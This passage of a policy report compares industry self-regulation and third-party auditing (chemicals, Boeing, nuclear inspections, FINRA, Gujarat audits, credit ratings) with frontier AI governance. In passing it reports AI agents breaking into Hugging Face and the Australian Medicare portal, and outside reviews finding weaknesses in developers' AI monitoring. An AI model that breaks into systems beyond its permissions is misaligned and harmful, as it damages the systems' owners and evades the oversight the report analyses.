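The association made outside checks optional in the mid-1990s, and about half of its members had used them by July 2000. In 2002, it announced that every member would need independent certification. It launched the system in 2005 and required members to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. Accredited auditing firms inspected companies' headquarters and some of their plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

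Andrew King describes these reforms as a constructive response to his research with Lenox. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he reports that the association also designed a system to discipline and help companies that did not comply. He cites later research suggesting that members became more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated.

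Studies of certification itself are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare how emissions changed at members' plants and at other chemical plants after certification became compulsory for members. It found no discernible average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) used a similar method for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

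One likely reason is that auditors certified a company's procedures rather than its results. Vidovic and colleagues explain in an early draft that a company had to show it had a system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress, but certification did not require a particular level of emissions. A company with modest goals and good records could presumably pass.

The draft also reports that by 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988. This left less for a voluntary programme to add, and non-members had to meet the same laws. The studies therefore cannot show how much certification would achieve in an industry with few rules, but they do suggest that adding an outside auditor to weak requirements may change little.

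Responsible Care seems to have been better at protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that it reduced how much members' troubles spilled over to the rest of the industry. King also reports that it raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern about the dangers of chemical production. That concern was one of the main reasons for companies to clean up, so a programme that reassures the public without reducing pollution can make the problem worse.

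### The Boeing 737 MAX

Responsible Care illustrates free-riding and poor information, but its members were not racing to release a product. Boeing was under pressure to release the 737 MAX quickly. Two of these passenger jets crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but had delegated part of its oversight to Boeing, so this was a failure of partly delegated regulation rather than of voluntary self-regulation.

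Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with more efficient engines, in December 2010. In July 2011, American Airlines, long a Boeing customer, placed a large order with Airbus. The following month, Boeing committed to putting new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. In its final report on the 737 MAX (2020), the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that competition with Airbus had put Boeing's staff under great pressure to limit costs and keep to the schedule.

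Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new one without simulator training, which would save airlines money. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Any new feature that might lead the FAA to require it therefore threatened one of the aircraft's main selling points.

MCAS was such a feature. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added this software to push the nose down automatically in certain conditions. It relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes, that sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

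The FAA allowed approved Boeing employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees and could affect their careers. The House committee cites a 2016 internal survey in which more than a third of respondents reported undue pressure.

Boeing also knew things that the FAA did not. The committee found that Boeing never told the FAA about a 2012 simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, a result he considered catastrophic. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it could move the nose further and operate at lower speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about this change. Those officials were responsible for training requirements and had approved the removal of MCAS from pilots' manuals. Boeing agreed to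 pay more than $2.5 billion, including compensation to airlines and victims' families. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

Secrecy was only part of the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation experts, found in 2019 that parts of the FAA knew about MCAS, but that separate groups had each received only fragments of the information. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that there could be about 15 more over the fleet's lifetime if the problem wasn't fixed. It still didn't act in time, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

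Boeing's managers probably misjudged the danger, because the crashes cost the company far more than it could have saved by avoiding simulator training. This fits the warning by Askell and colleagues that an overconfident company will underinvest even in protecting its own customers. External harm therefore cannot fully explain Boeing's choices either. Delegation alone is also an incomplete explanation, because the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. Delegation was more dangerous when a company trailed a rival and had a financial reason to make changes look small, and the regulator depended on that company for information.

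### What carries over to AI?

Frontier developers share a reputation to some extent, as chemical companies did. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic also searched its old records for similar incidents. Joint promises can therefore benefit careless developers at the expense of careful ones. Anthropic and xAI both signed the White House accord, but Anthropic got the best grade in the 2026 safety index and xAI failed. A customer who knew only that both had signed could not tell which company had which grade.

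The accord also resembles Responsible Care in requiring controls without setting a limit on harm. It goes further than the chemical industry's certification in that its auditors are supposed to assess whether the controls work. But if each developer writes its own standards, a favourable audit may still be weak evidence that outsiders are safe. The distributors' experience suggests that large business customers could enforce stricter rules by refusing to buy from developers that failed an audit, at least for risks those customers cared about.

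The contrast between accidents and pollution suggests that AI developers' voluntary efforts are most likely to succeed against faults that hurt the developer or its customers. Progress on those faults may therefore not be evidence of progress in protecting third parties.

Boeing's case shows a risk of regulation that relies on developers' own tests. An agency could receive many documents about a model and still miss a late change that made it more dangerous. The comparison has limits, because a plane crash is impossible to hide and leads to an official investigation. A model's harmful actions may go unnoticed for months, as OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal did.

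Researchers would also find it much harder to repeat the chemical studies for AI. The Toxic Release Inventory began before Responsible Care and required reports from both member and non-member plants. Plants estimated their own emissions, so the data were imperfect, but the same reporting rules applied to all of them. AI has no comparable public register of how much safety work developers do. California's SB 53 requires some disclosure about incidents, but the number of incidents a developer finds depends on how hard it looks.

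There are also far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, and most of the leading ones have signed at least one set of joint promises. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when almost every company in an industry joins a programme at the same time, the programme's effects are hard to identify. In the chemical studies, members of Responsible Care could be compared with more than a thousand companies outside it.

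Even a compulsory AI register would need a meaningful measure of safety. Regulators can use toxicity to compare a pound of arsenic with a pound of alcohol, but hours of safety testing are harder to compare because one may uncover a serious flaw while another merely repeats an earlier test. Developers could report the computing power they use for safety under a common definition, but this would measure effort rather than results. Responsible Care's members could show plenty of effort while their emissions fell no faster than those of other companies.

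## When has self-regulation worked?

The American companies that run nuclear power plants have inspected one another for more than 45 years. They started after a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A presidential commission concluded that obeying government rules was not enough to run a plant safely, and urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Rees wrote the first in-depth account of what followed, *Hostages of Each Other*, and treats it as a surprising success for self-regulation. The companies were hostages in the sense that an accident at one plant could ruin the owners of all the others.

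### Inspections, ratings and insurance

INPO is a non-profit with a yearly budget of about $110 million, most of it from members' dues. All 22 organisations with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belong to it, and their chief executives dominate its board. The government's own regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes a part in which INPO describes its own work:

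1. Inspectors visit each plant about every two years. Teams of roughly 18 to 25 experts alternate with smaller ones, and both include staff from other utilities.
2. The inspectors watch people at work and test control-room crews on simulated emergencies.
3. They score the plant from 1 to 5 and tell the utility's chief executive the results at a closing meeting.
4. INPO checks afterwards that the utility has fixed the problems.
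5. If the utility does not respond, INPO's head goes to its chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. INPO can finally suspend its membership.

INPO has no legal power over its members. GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, describes it as working through peer pressure and shared experience. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and it gained more authority after a review by senior executives. Its pressure can lead to a plant's shutdown or a change of executives, according to the same slides.

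INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential so that staff will talk frankly to inspectors. It relies on chief executives and the industry's insurer to act on its findings, because customers cannot use a secret rating to choose a safer supplier. INPO gives the rating to the chief executive, who can order repairs, and sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' collective insurer. A poor rating can raise a utility's premiums. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance at all.

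The NRC licenses plants, inspects them and punishes violations, regardless of INPO's opinion of them. If INPO discovers a breach of federal rules and the utility does not report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. The GAO examined the relationship and found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although the NRC had cut back one type of inspection in 1982 because INPO did similar work.

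The GAO found that on about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. As a result, the public might not have known about problems that the utilities knew about.

### Did INPO make the plants safer?

The plants have improved. A presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in earlier decades and a fall in "collective radiation accident rates" to a sixth of their 1980s level. At the end of 2024, the typical plant's capability factor, the share of its maximum output it can supply, was above 93%. This measures reliability more directly than safety, but frequent breakdowns would lower it.

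Sudden reactor shutdowns became more frequent in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows. INPO also wants to halve the number of "consequential events", which it regards as possible forerunners of worse ones. It called this goal "challenging" in its January 2025 account. A year later, INPO executive Jeff Place said that the industry had beaten its annual target every year (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Both statements could be true if the early targets were modest. Outsiders can't easily check, because INPO shares most of its detailed data only with its members.

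It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. Researchers compared chemical companies inside and outside that industry's programme, but they can't do the same for nuclear plants because every American utility with one has belonged to INPO. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. The Deepwater Horizon commission credited INPO only "in part", and Place told Gallier that the utilities' own staff deserved most of the credit.

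Utilities also had a financial reason to improve. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Place puts the cost of recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. Camacho also describes a 1998 MIT modelling study, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. This is some evidence that INPO made a difference, but on outcomes that plant owners already wanted to improve. Responsible Care likewise had better results on accidents that cost members money than on pollution that mostly harmed others.

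### Why the utilities accepted it

James Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run INPO, gave a talk about why its model works and why other industries can't copy it. His slides, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), list several differences between nuclear power and other industries. The table compares the main conditions in nuclear power with those in frontier AI.

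| | Nuclear utilities | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Mostly regional, with little contest for customers | The same customers, often worldwide |
| Trade secrets | Few, because plants use very similar technology | Many, including training methods and data |
| Effect of one company's accident | Could close or halt plants everywhere | Investigations and bad publicity so far |
| Inspectors' access | The whole plant, its staff and its data | Whatever the company allows |
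| Government regulator | Licenses and inspects every plant | No US agency licenses frontier models |

Competition may be the most important difference. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a careless utility in another state. In the two-developer example, a developer that takes care gives up much of its chance of winning the prize, but a regional monopoly is not competing for one. Competition has since reached some electricity markets, and INPO reports that its members still share safety information. So companies that are used to cooperating may not need monopolies to continue, though monopolies probably made it easier to start.

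The nuclear utilities had a reason to insist on high standards because they feared one another's accidents. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling noted in 2011 that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades, even though the meltdown was contained. AI developers also share a reputation, but their business depends on it much less. OpenAI began releasing its Astra model less than two months after admitting that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, and no government stopped rival developers from selling their models. A worse accident might frighten developers into cooperating, as Three Mile Island did the utilities, but only after harming the public.

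The access that INPO's inspectors get may be easier to copy. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". AI developers could let inspectors from rival companies watch their tests and read their incident records, but those inspectors would also see how the models work. By contrast, an inspector from a utility in the next state learns little that would help his company take the host's customers.

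New nuclear companies offer a rough test of these explanations because many of them, like AI developers, have investors to satisfy and competing designs to protect. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. Place acknowledged to Gallier that intellectual property was an obstacle, and said INPO was drawing up confidentiality agreements with some developers. INPO told Camacho it had signed such agreements with seven more firms. Most of the new companies have yet to build a reactor, and they may join once they have plants to insure.

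### When the standard-setter is also a lobbyist

The oil industry had deep technical expertise, and its American Petroleum Institute wrote widely used safety standards. But the institute was also the industry's main lobbyist, and the Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that lobbying had compromised its work on standards. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. The government then adopted many of these standards as regulations, so the regulations had the same weaknesses.

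Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked in offshore oil and gas was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission took this as a sign that regulation and safety culture, not the work itself, explained the difference. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power, because that could damage its credibility as an inspector.

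### Compulsory self-regulation in finance

INPO depends on companies' willingness to join, but American law requires stockbrokers to join a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under government supervision. The main one is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which has more than 3,000 member firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

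Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains how FINRA works. FINRA writes rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and the treatment of customers. It inspects firms and can fine them, make them repay customers, suspend them or bar them from the business. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Most of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry, although industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget.

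The SEC must approve major changes to FINRA's rules after a period of public comment, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. A broker that dislikes the rules cannot leave FINRA and keep trading, so FINRA does not have the chemical association's problem of members resigning under pressure.

FINRA's record is mixed. In 1994, before it took its present form, a scandal broke over dealers on the Nasdaq stock market who had avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on the governing board. Bernard Madoff later ran an enormous fraud from a FINRA member firm, and FINRA then set up an office for whistleblowers. FINRA also disciplined very few investment bankers from the financial crisis in 2008 to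 the middle of 2013, more likely because bankers had little to fear from it than because there was little misconduct to punish.

Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, objected that FINRA controls an important part of the securities markets with limited accountability. Thomas replies that the SEC has repeatedly compared the system with alternatives and judged that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. The SEC has a stake in that judgment, since it would have to do much of FINRA's work itself if FINRA closed. As with INPO, there is no similar group of firms outside FINRA's regulation to use as a comparison.

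### Why an industry body might be too lenient

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, asked how strictly an industry body would enforce rules against fraud if it cared only about its members' welfare. In their model, a client hires an agent to make an investment that turns out well or badly. The client cannot see the result, so the agent may report a bad one and keep the difference. There are two ways to keep the agent honest:

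- The industry body can investigate reports of bad results and punish the agents who lied.
- The client can promise the agent a large share of any good result that he reports.

Investigating agents costs clients less than paying them generously to be honest. But agents earn more when the self-regulatory body rarely investigates, because clients then have to rely on generous pay. The body therefore investigates less often than clients would choose. It does not stop altogether, because clients who expect too poor a deal will take their money elsewhere. Agents compete for clients in this model, but they all benefit from the weak enforcement.

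Now add a government that can also investigate, though at greater cost. It watches what the industry body does and then decides whether to do more. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, calculated the payoffs for a version in which each government investigation costs four times as much as one by the industry body:

| Share of bad results the industry body investigates | Gains if there is no government | What the government would do | Gains if there is a government |
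|---|---|---|---|
| None | Members 10, clients 1 | Investigate 67% | Members 8, clients 6 |
| 32% | Members 17, clients 7 | Investigate another 32% | Members 10, clients 9 |
| 67% | Members 11, clients 13 | Nothing | Members 11, clients 13 |

If the government can't step in, the body investigates 32% of bad results, which is best for its members. Clients would prefer 67%. Once the government can step in, the body does best by investigating 67% itself, because its members would earn even less if it left the job to the government. The threat transfers 6 from members to clients, and the government never has to investigate.

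A regulator whose threat works can therefore look unnecessary, because the industry body is strict and the regulator is idle. Removing the regulator would cut enforcement from 67% to 32%. The NRC is now planning fewer inspections at power plants, and Camacho reports that Nieh has justified this partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. Fewer inspections may do little harm if utilities are careful mainly because they fear one another's accidents, but standards could slip if they are careful partly because the NRC is watching.

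Van Koten and Ortmann also tested the model in a Prague laboratory with 168 participants, who played ten rounds in pairs, one choosing for the industry body and the other for the government. By the last few rounds, 50% to 60% of pairs reached the predicted outcome, compared with the 11% expected from random choices. Participants playing the government usually found their best response, but those playing the industry body had more trouble because they had to work out what the government would do next. The experiment shows that many people can learn to respond to such a threat when they can see the payoffs in a table, whereas a real industry body has to guess how far a government would go.

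*Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) presents a later model in which an industry body can also hurt customers by investigating agents, even if its investigations are accurate. Customers can discipline an agent by leaving when his results look suspicious, and investigations can displace this penalty.

### What these models imply for an AI body

Developers in a race can benefit as a group from strict rules, unlike the agents in DeMarzo and colleagues' model, who benefit from weak ones. In the two-developer example, both earn slightly more when both are careful than when both race, so an industry body that served only its members would want to stop them racing. A developer gains at most 26.4 by going fast, so if every breach were caught, a fine above that amount would make being careful its best choice whatever its rival did. If the body caught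 only half of all breaches, the fine would have to be more than 52.8.

However, members want strict rules only up to a point. The developers in the example pay only 40 of the 1,000 that an accident costs, so they would not want a rule that cost them more than it saved them, however many outsiders it protected. An industry body could end the race between its members and still leave most of the harm to outsiders unaddressed. A government would have to insist on the additional protection. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the government's threat to intervene works because the government cares about clients. A government that cared mainly about staying ahead of other countries might not threaten much.

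### Proposals for frontier AI

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, made the most detailed proposal of 2026 for a body like FINRA in frontier AI. Congress would create an agency to supervise the body and require companies to join it if they exceeded certain thresholds, perhaps based on computing power, revenue and research spending. The body would cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, but not matters such as copyright and job losses. Its rules could set minimum testing periods or a minimum share of revenue to spend on safety. If a model scored above a danger threshold on a biology test, for example, the developer would have to complete further tests before releasing it. A developer that released the model without completing them could be fined or have to withdraw it.

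He would build this on the Frontier Model Forum. By his count in April 2026, its members included every major frontier developer except xAI. The forum can help them share information and coordinate how they manage risks, but it cannot make a developer join or stay, fine a member, or block a release. No government agency approves its recommendations, and without an antitrust exemption, its members would take a legal risk if they agreed to delay their models. INPO has no legal authority either, but it has more power over utilities than the forum has over developers because it can inspect every plant and influence the plant's insurance bill.

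California's SB 813 would take a milder approach. A state commission would license private organisations to verify developers' safety, and developers that passed would get some protection from lawsuits. Because participation would be voluntary, Thomas thinks the bill would not stop developers from undercutting one another.

One objection to an AI version of FINRA is that it would have perhaps a dozen members instead of 3,000. Thomas thinks a small group would be easier to watch, and that a fraudster like Madoff could not hide in it. The example of INPO, which has 22 members, also suggests that a small body can be strict. But its members might be harder to punish. If FINRA bars a broker, the broker's customers can choose from thousands of others. Barring one of the few leading AI developers would disrupt many businesses and perhaps the government's own work, so a developer might not believe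 a threat to bar it.

The largest companies could also dominate the body. Under Thomas's plan, every member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, but he does not say that the independents must be in the majority, which FINRA requires. Developers' staff would also help write the audit rules. The petroleum institute's history suggests that such a body might settle on rules its members already meet. Thomas is less worried that established companies would use the rules to keep out new ones, because compliance would add little to the billions of dollars a frontier model already costs to build.

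Speed is another difficulty. FINRA takes a few months to make a major rule change, which would be fast for a government, but an AI rule made at that pace could still take effect after the model that prompted it was on sale. Thomas would let the body update tests immediately and give the agency time to reverse the change. That should help when everybody agrees on the danger and only the test is out of date, but less so with a new kind of danger, which might need a new rule.

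Thomas overstates the case when he claims that compulsory membership "directly neutralizes the race to the bottom". Developers could still race on anything the rules did not cover or the inspectors could not see, and an American law would not easily bind developers in China. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Mark, he acknowledges that he has not yet specified many details of how the body would adapt FINRA's model and govern itself.

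### What the successes have in common

In his article for the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King lists three features of effective programmes: they can punish members directly, they check compliance impartially, often through outsiders, and they give members a way to revise the rules. He adds that they rely on pressure from other organisations or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. INPO fits this description well, and so does the chemical distributors' association. The association expelled members that refused outside checks, and its members needed the manufacturers' business.

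FINRA has all these features too, and stronger legal powers than either, yet its record is disputed. One likely reason is that a broker who overcharges his clients does little harm to other brokers and may even make it easier for them to do the same. INPO's members, by contrast, stood to lose if one of them was careless. The fishermen in King's example from Port Lincoln, Australia, also stood to lose from each other's overfishing. They agreed to catch fewer lobsters and tuna, and their profits rose because the stocks recovered.

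These are three fairly clear successes, but only INPO dealt with the danger of a catastrophe. The fishermen were protecting their own future catch. The distributors' association enforced its rules, but enforcement alone doesn't show that its members had fewer accidents. Writers also pick these cases because they turned out well, so we don't know how many industries with the same features have failed. Ellis notes that people in medicine, oil refining, and oil and gas exploration have looked into copying INPO, but the title of his talk, "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?", suggests he thinks it can't be copied.

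## Can outside auditors close the information gap?

Nuclear utilities let one another's staff inspect their plants, but AI developers would reveal trade secrets to competitors if they did the same. An auditor that builds no models is less of a threat. It could review a developer's records, keep the details private and publish only its verdict.

### What a trusted audit could do

Customers could use an auditor's verdict to choose a safer product. In the earlier example based on Akerlof's argument, a company makes the safe product if proving its safety costs less than 10 per sale. An audit that buyers trusted could provide that proof.

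The audit wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose every company makes the safe product, and buyers pay 100 for anything that passes an audit and 60 for anything that fails. A company that switched to the less safe product would save 30 in production costs but get 40 less for it if the auditor caught it. Switching would therefore lower its profit if the auditor caught more than three-quarters of such products.

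Rivals could use an auditor's verdict too. In the repeated race, a developer that breaks its promise gains more the longer its rival takes to find out. An auditor that reported breaches quickly could therefore make promises more credible, even without a larger penalty. In a stag hunt, an auditor's confirmation that the others had slowed down might be enough to end the race.

All this assumes that the auditor is honest and careful. But the company under audit usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee. If it expects a bad result, it will look for an auditor likely to overlook the problem, and an auditor with a reputation for strictness will lose clients. Most of the harm from a lenient report falls on other people. Auditors may therefore provide too little scrutiny for much the same reason that developers provide too little safety.

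### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to test a way to change auditors' incentives. The regulator had required highly polluting plants to commission yearly audits since 1996. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to both the plant and the regulator.

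Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules looked strict in other respects. An auditor who filed a false report could lose its licence, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably reported some measurements they had not taken.

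The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
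4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, engineers also re-checked a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

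Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors put most of their readings just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
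| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that re-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, though the 39% suggests that some auditors still understated pollution. Better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the improvement, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one.

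About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, mostly because they released less into the water. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% cuts it by almost half. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

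How the regulator enforced its limits helps explain this pattern. It seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. Truthful audits therefore mattered most to the worst polluters. If the regulator had ignored the reports, plants would have had little reason to clean up, however honest their auditors were.

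### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part contributed, because they had too few plants to test the parts separately and every plant in the new system got the whole package. The accuracy pay started later than the other parts, and the pollution that auditors reported jumped when it did. This suggests that the pay had its own effect, assuming nothing else changed at the same time. They also found tentative signs that re-checks mattered, since auditors at plants in the old system reported more accurately after a recent re-check.

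The researchers think the Gujarat measures (random assignment, higher flat fees and re-checks) probably depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some re-checks. Higher fees without re-checks might only have given auditors more money to keep or hand back to the plant. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors unable to afford the measurements. A company that adopts only one of these measures, such as a flat fee, therefore cannot cite Gujarat as evidence that its audits are reliable.

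The reform seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The costs include the extra monitoring and some of what plants spent on cleaning up. They also measured results for only two years, and the engineers who did the re-checks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

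### When auditors compete for clients

Competition among auditors may not raise standards the way it can for other services, because a client that wants a pass will see a more lenient auditor as providing a better service.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private stations in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not attract drivers by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were less likely to return to the same station the next year, and the station could also lose repair work worth far more than the test fee.

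Stations with more competitors within 0.2 miles passed a higher share of cars, even after the researchers allowed for each car's model, age and mileage. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby, so the effect seems to come from competition for customers. New stations were especially lenient when they faced competition. But each extra competitor raised the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points from an average of 93%, enough to pass only about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

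The effect may be small only because New York's stations already had plenty of competition. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area and many areas have only one. When a competitor entered, older cars became nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass their full inspection at existing stations. Stations failed about 10% of cars on emissions before entry and about half as many afterwards. The effect was largest when a monopoly got its first rival, and further rivals added little.

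Nearby monitoring stations recorded about 20% more air pollution after a competitor arrived, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents. They suggest that drivers who learn that their brakes are faulty may repair them or drive more carefully, even if the car passed inspection. Drivers have less reason to fix an exhaust that mainly harms other people. As with the chemical industry's voluntary programme, people outside the transaction seem to have been harmed most.

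Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area a single inspection company, chosen by competitive bidding. Where that is not possible, they suggest assigning drivers to stations. Both remedies stop drivers from choosing a lenient station, just as random assignment stopped the plants in Gujarat from choosing a lenient auditor.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to default. The borrower usually pays for it, and investors read it for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the market, but Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

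Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded. Where Fitch had a larger share, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to bond prices and predicted default less well. In one estimate, where Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

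One explanation is that competition makes an agency's reputation less valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generous rating brings an agency 10 in extra business but has a 20% chance of causing a scandal that destroys its future profits. If those profits are worth 100, the expected loss is 20 and the agency is better off being strict. If a new competitor reduces them to 40, the expected loss falls to 8, which is less than the 10 the agency gains from being generous.

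The evidence on ratings is disputed, however. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined Fitch's growth, controlling for unobserved differences between industries, and found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. By contrast, a study described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023) found that global agencies gave more inflated ratings across many countries after losing market power. The Chilean evidence that competition corrupts inspectors is stronger, because researchers could follow the same cars and stations before and after a competitor arrived.

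Competition might work better if the people who rely on a verdict paid for it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Large business customers of AI companies could jointly pay for audits, but they would still have little reason to pay for tests of dangers to strangers.

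### Who chooses the evaluators of frontier models?

Frontier developers usually decide who examines their models and how much the examiners may see. Under the White House accord of September 2026, each company still hires its own auditor. If many audit firms enter this new market, developers will have more chances to find a lenient one. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that American experience shows this incentive is not enough without official oversight.

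A developer can influence an evaluator without paying it. METR, for example, is a non-profit, but it cannot study a developer's internal systems without the developer's permission. An evaluator that expects to need access again has some reason to avoid a harsh report, just as a paid auditor does if it wants to keep a client. The existing reviews show that this pressure does not always stop evaluators from reporting problems. METR's David Rein found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, and METR and Redwood Research published several weaknesses in OpenAI's. But these companies had agreed to the reviews, and a developer with more to hide might have refused.

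In three weeks with Anthropic's monitoring, Rein found faults but could not show that he had found them all. Evaluators also learn little from a short visit about what happens during the rest of the year. In Gujarat, plants knew in advance when auditors would come and could run their pollution controls harder that day. Similarly, a developer could put its most careful staff on a project during a review, or postpone a risky training run until the evaluators had left.

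The OpenAI review shows another limit of outside audits. By their own account, METR and Redwood had not verified the company's fixes when they published, so a customer who read their report learned about past weaknesses but had to take OpenAI's word that the present system was better.

A developer that controls which audits are published can also mislead outsiders even when its auditors are honest. Suppose a developer hires three auditors, each with an independent 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, and publishes only the most favorable report. A flawed model would then get at least one clean report about 66% of the time. Announcing every audit before it starts would make selective publication harder, because outsiders would notice when a report failed to appear.

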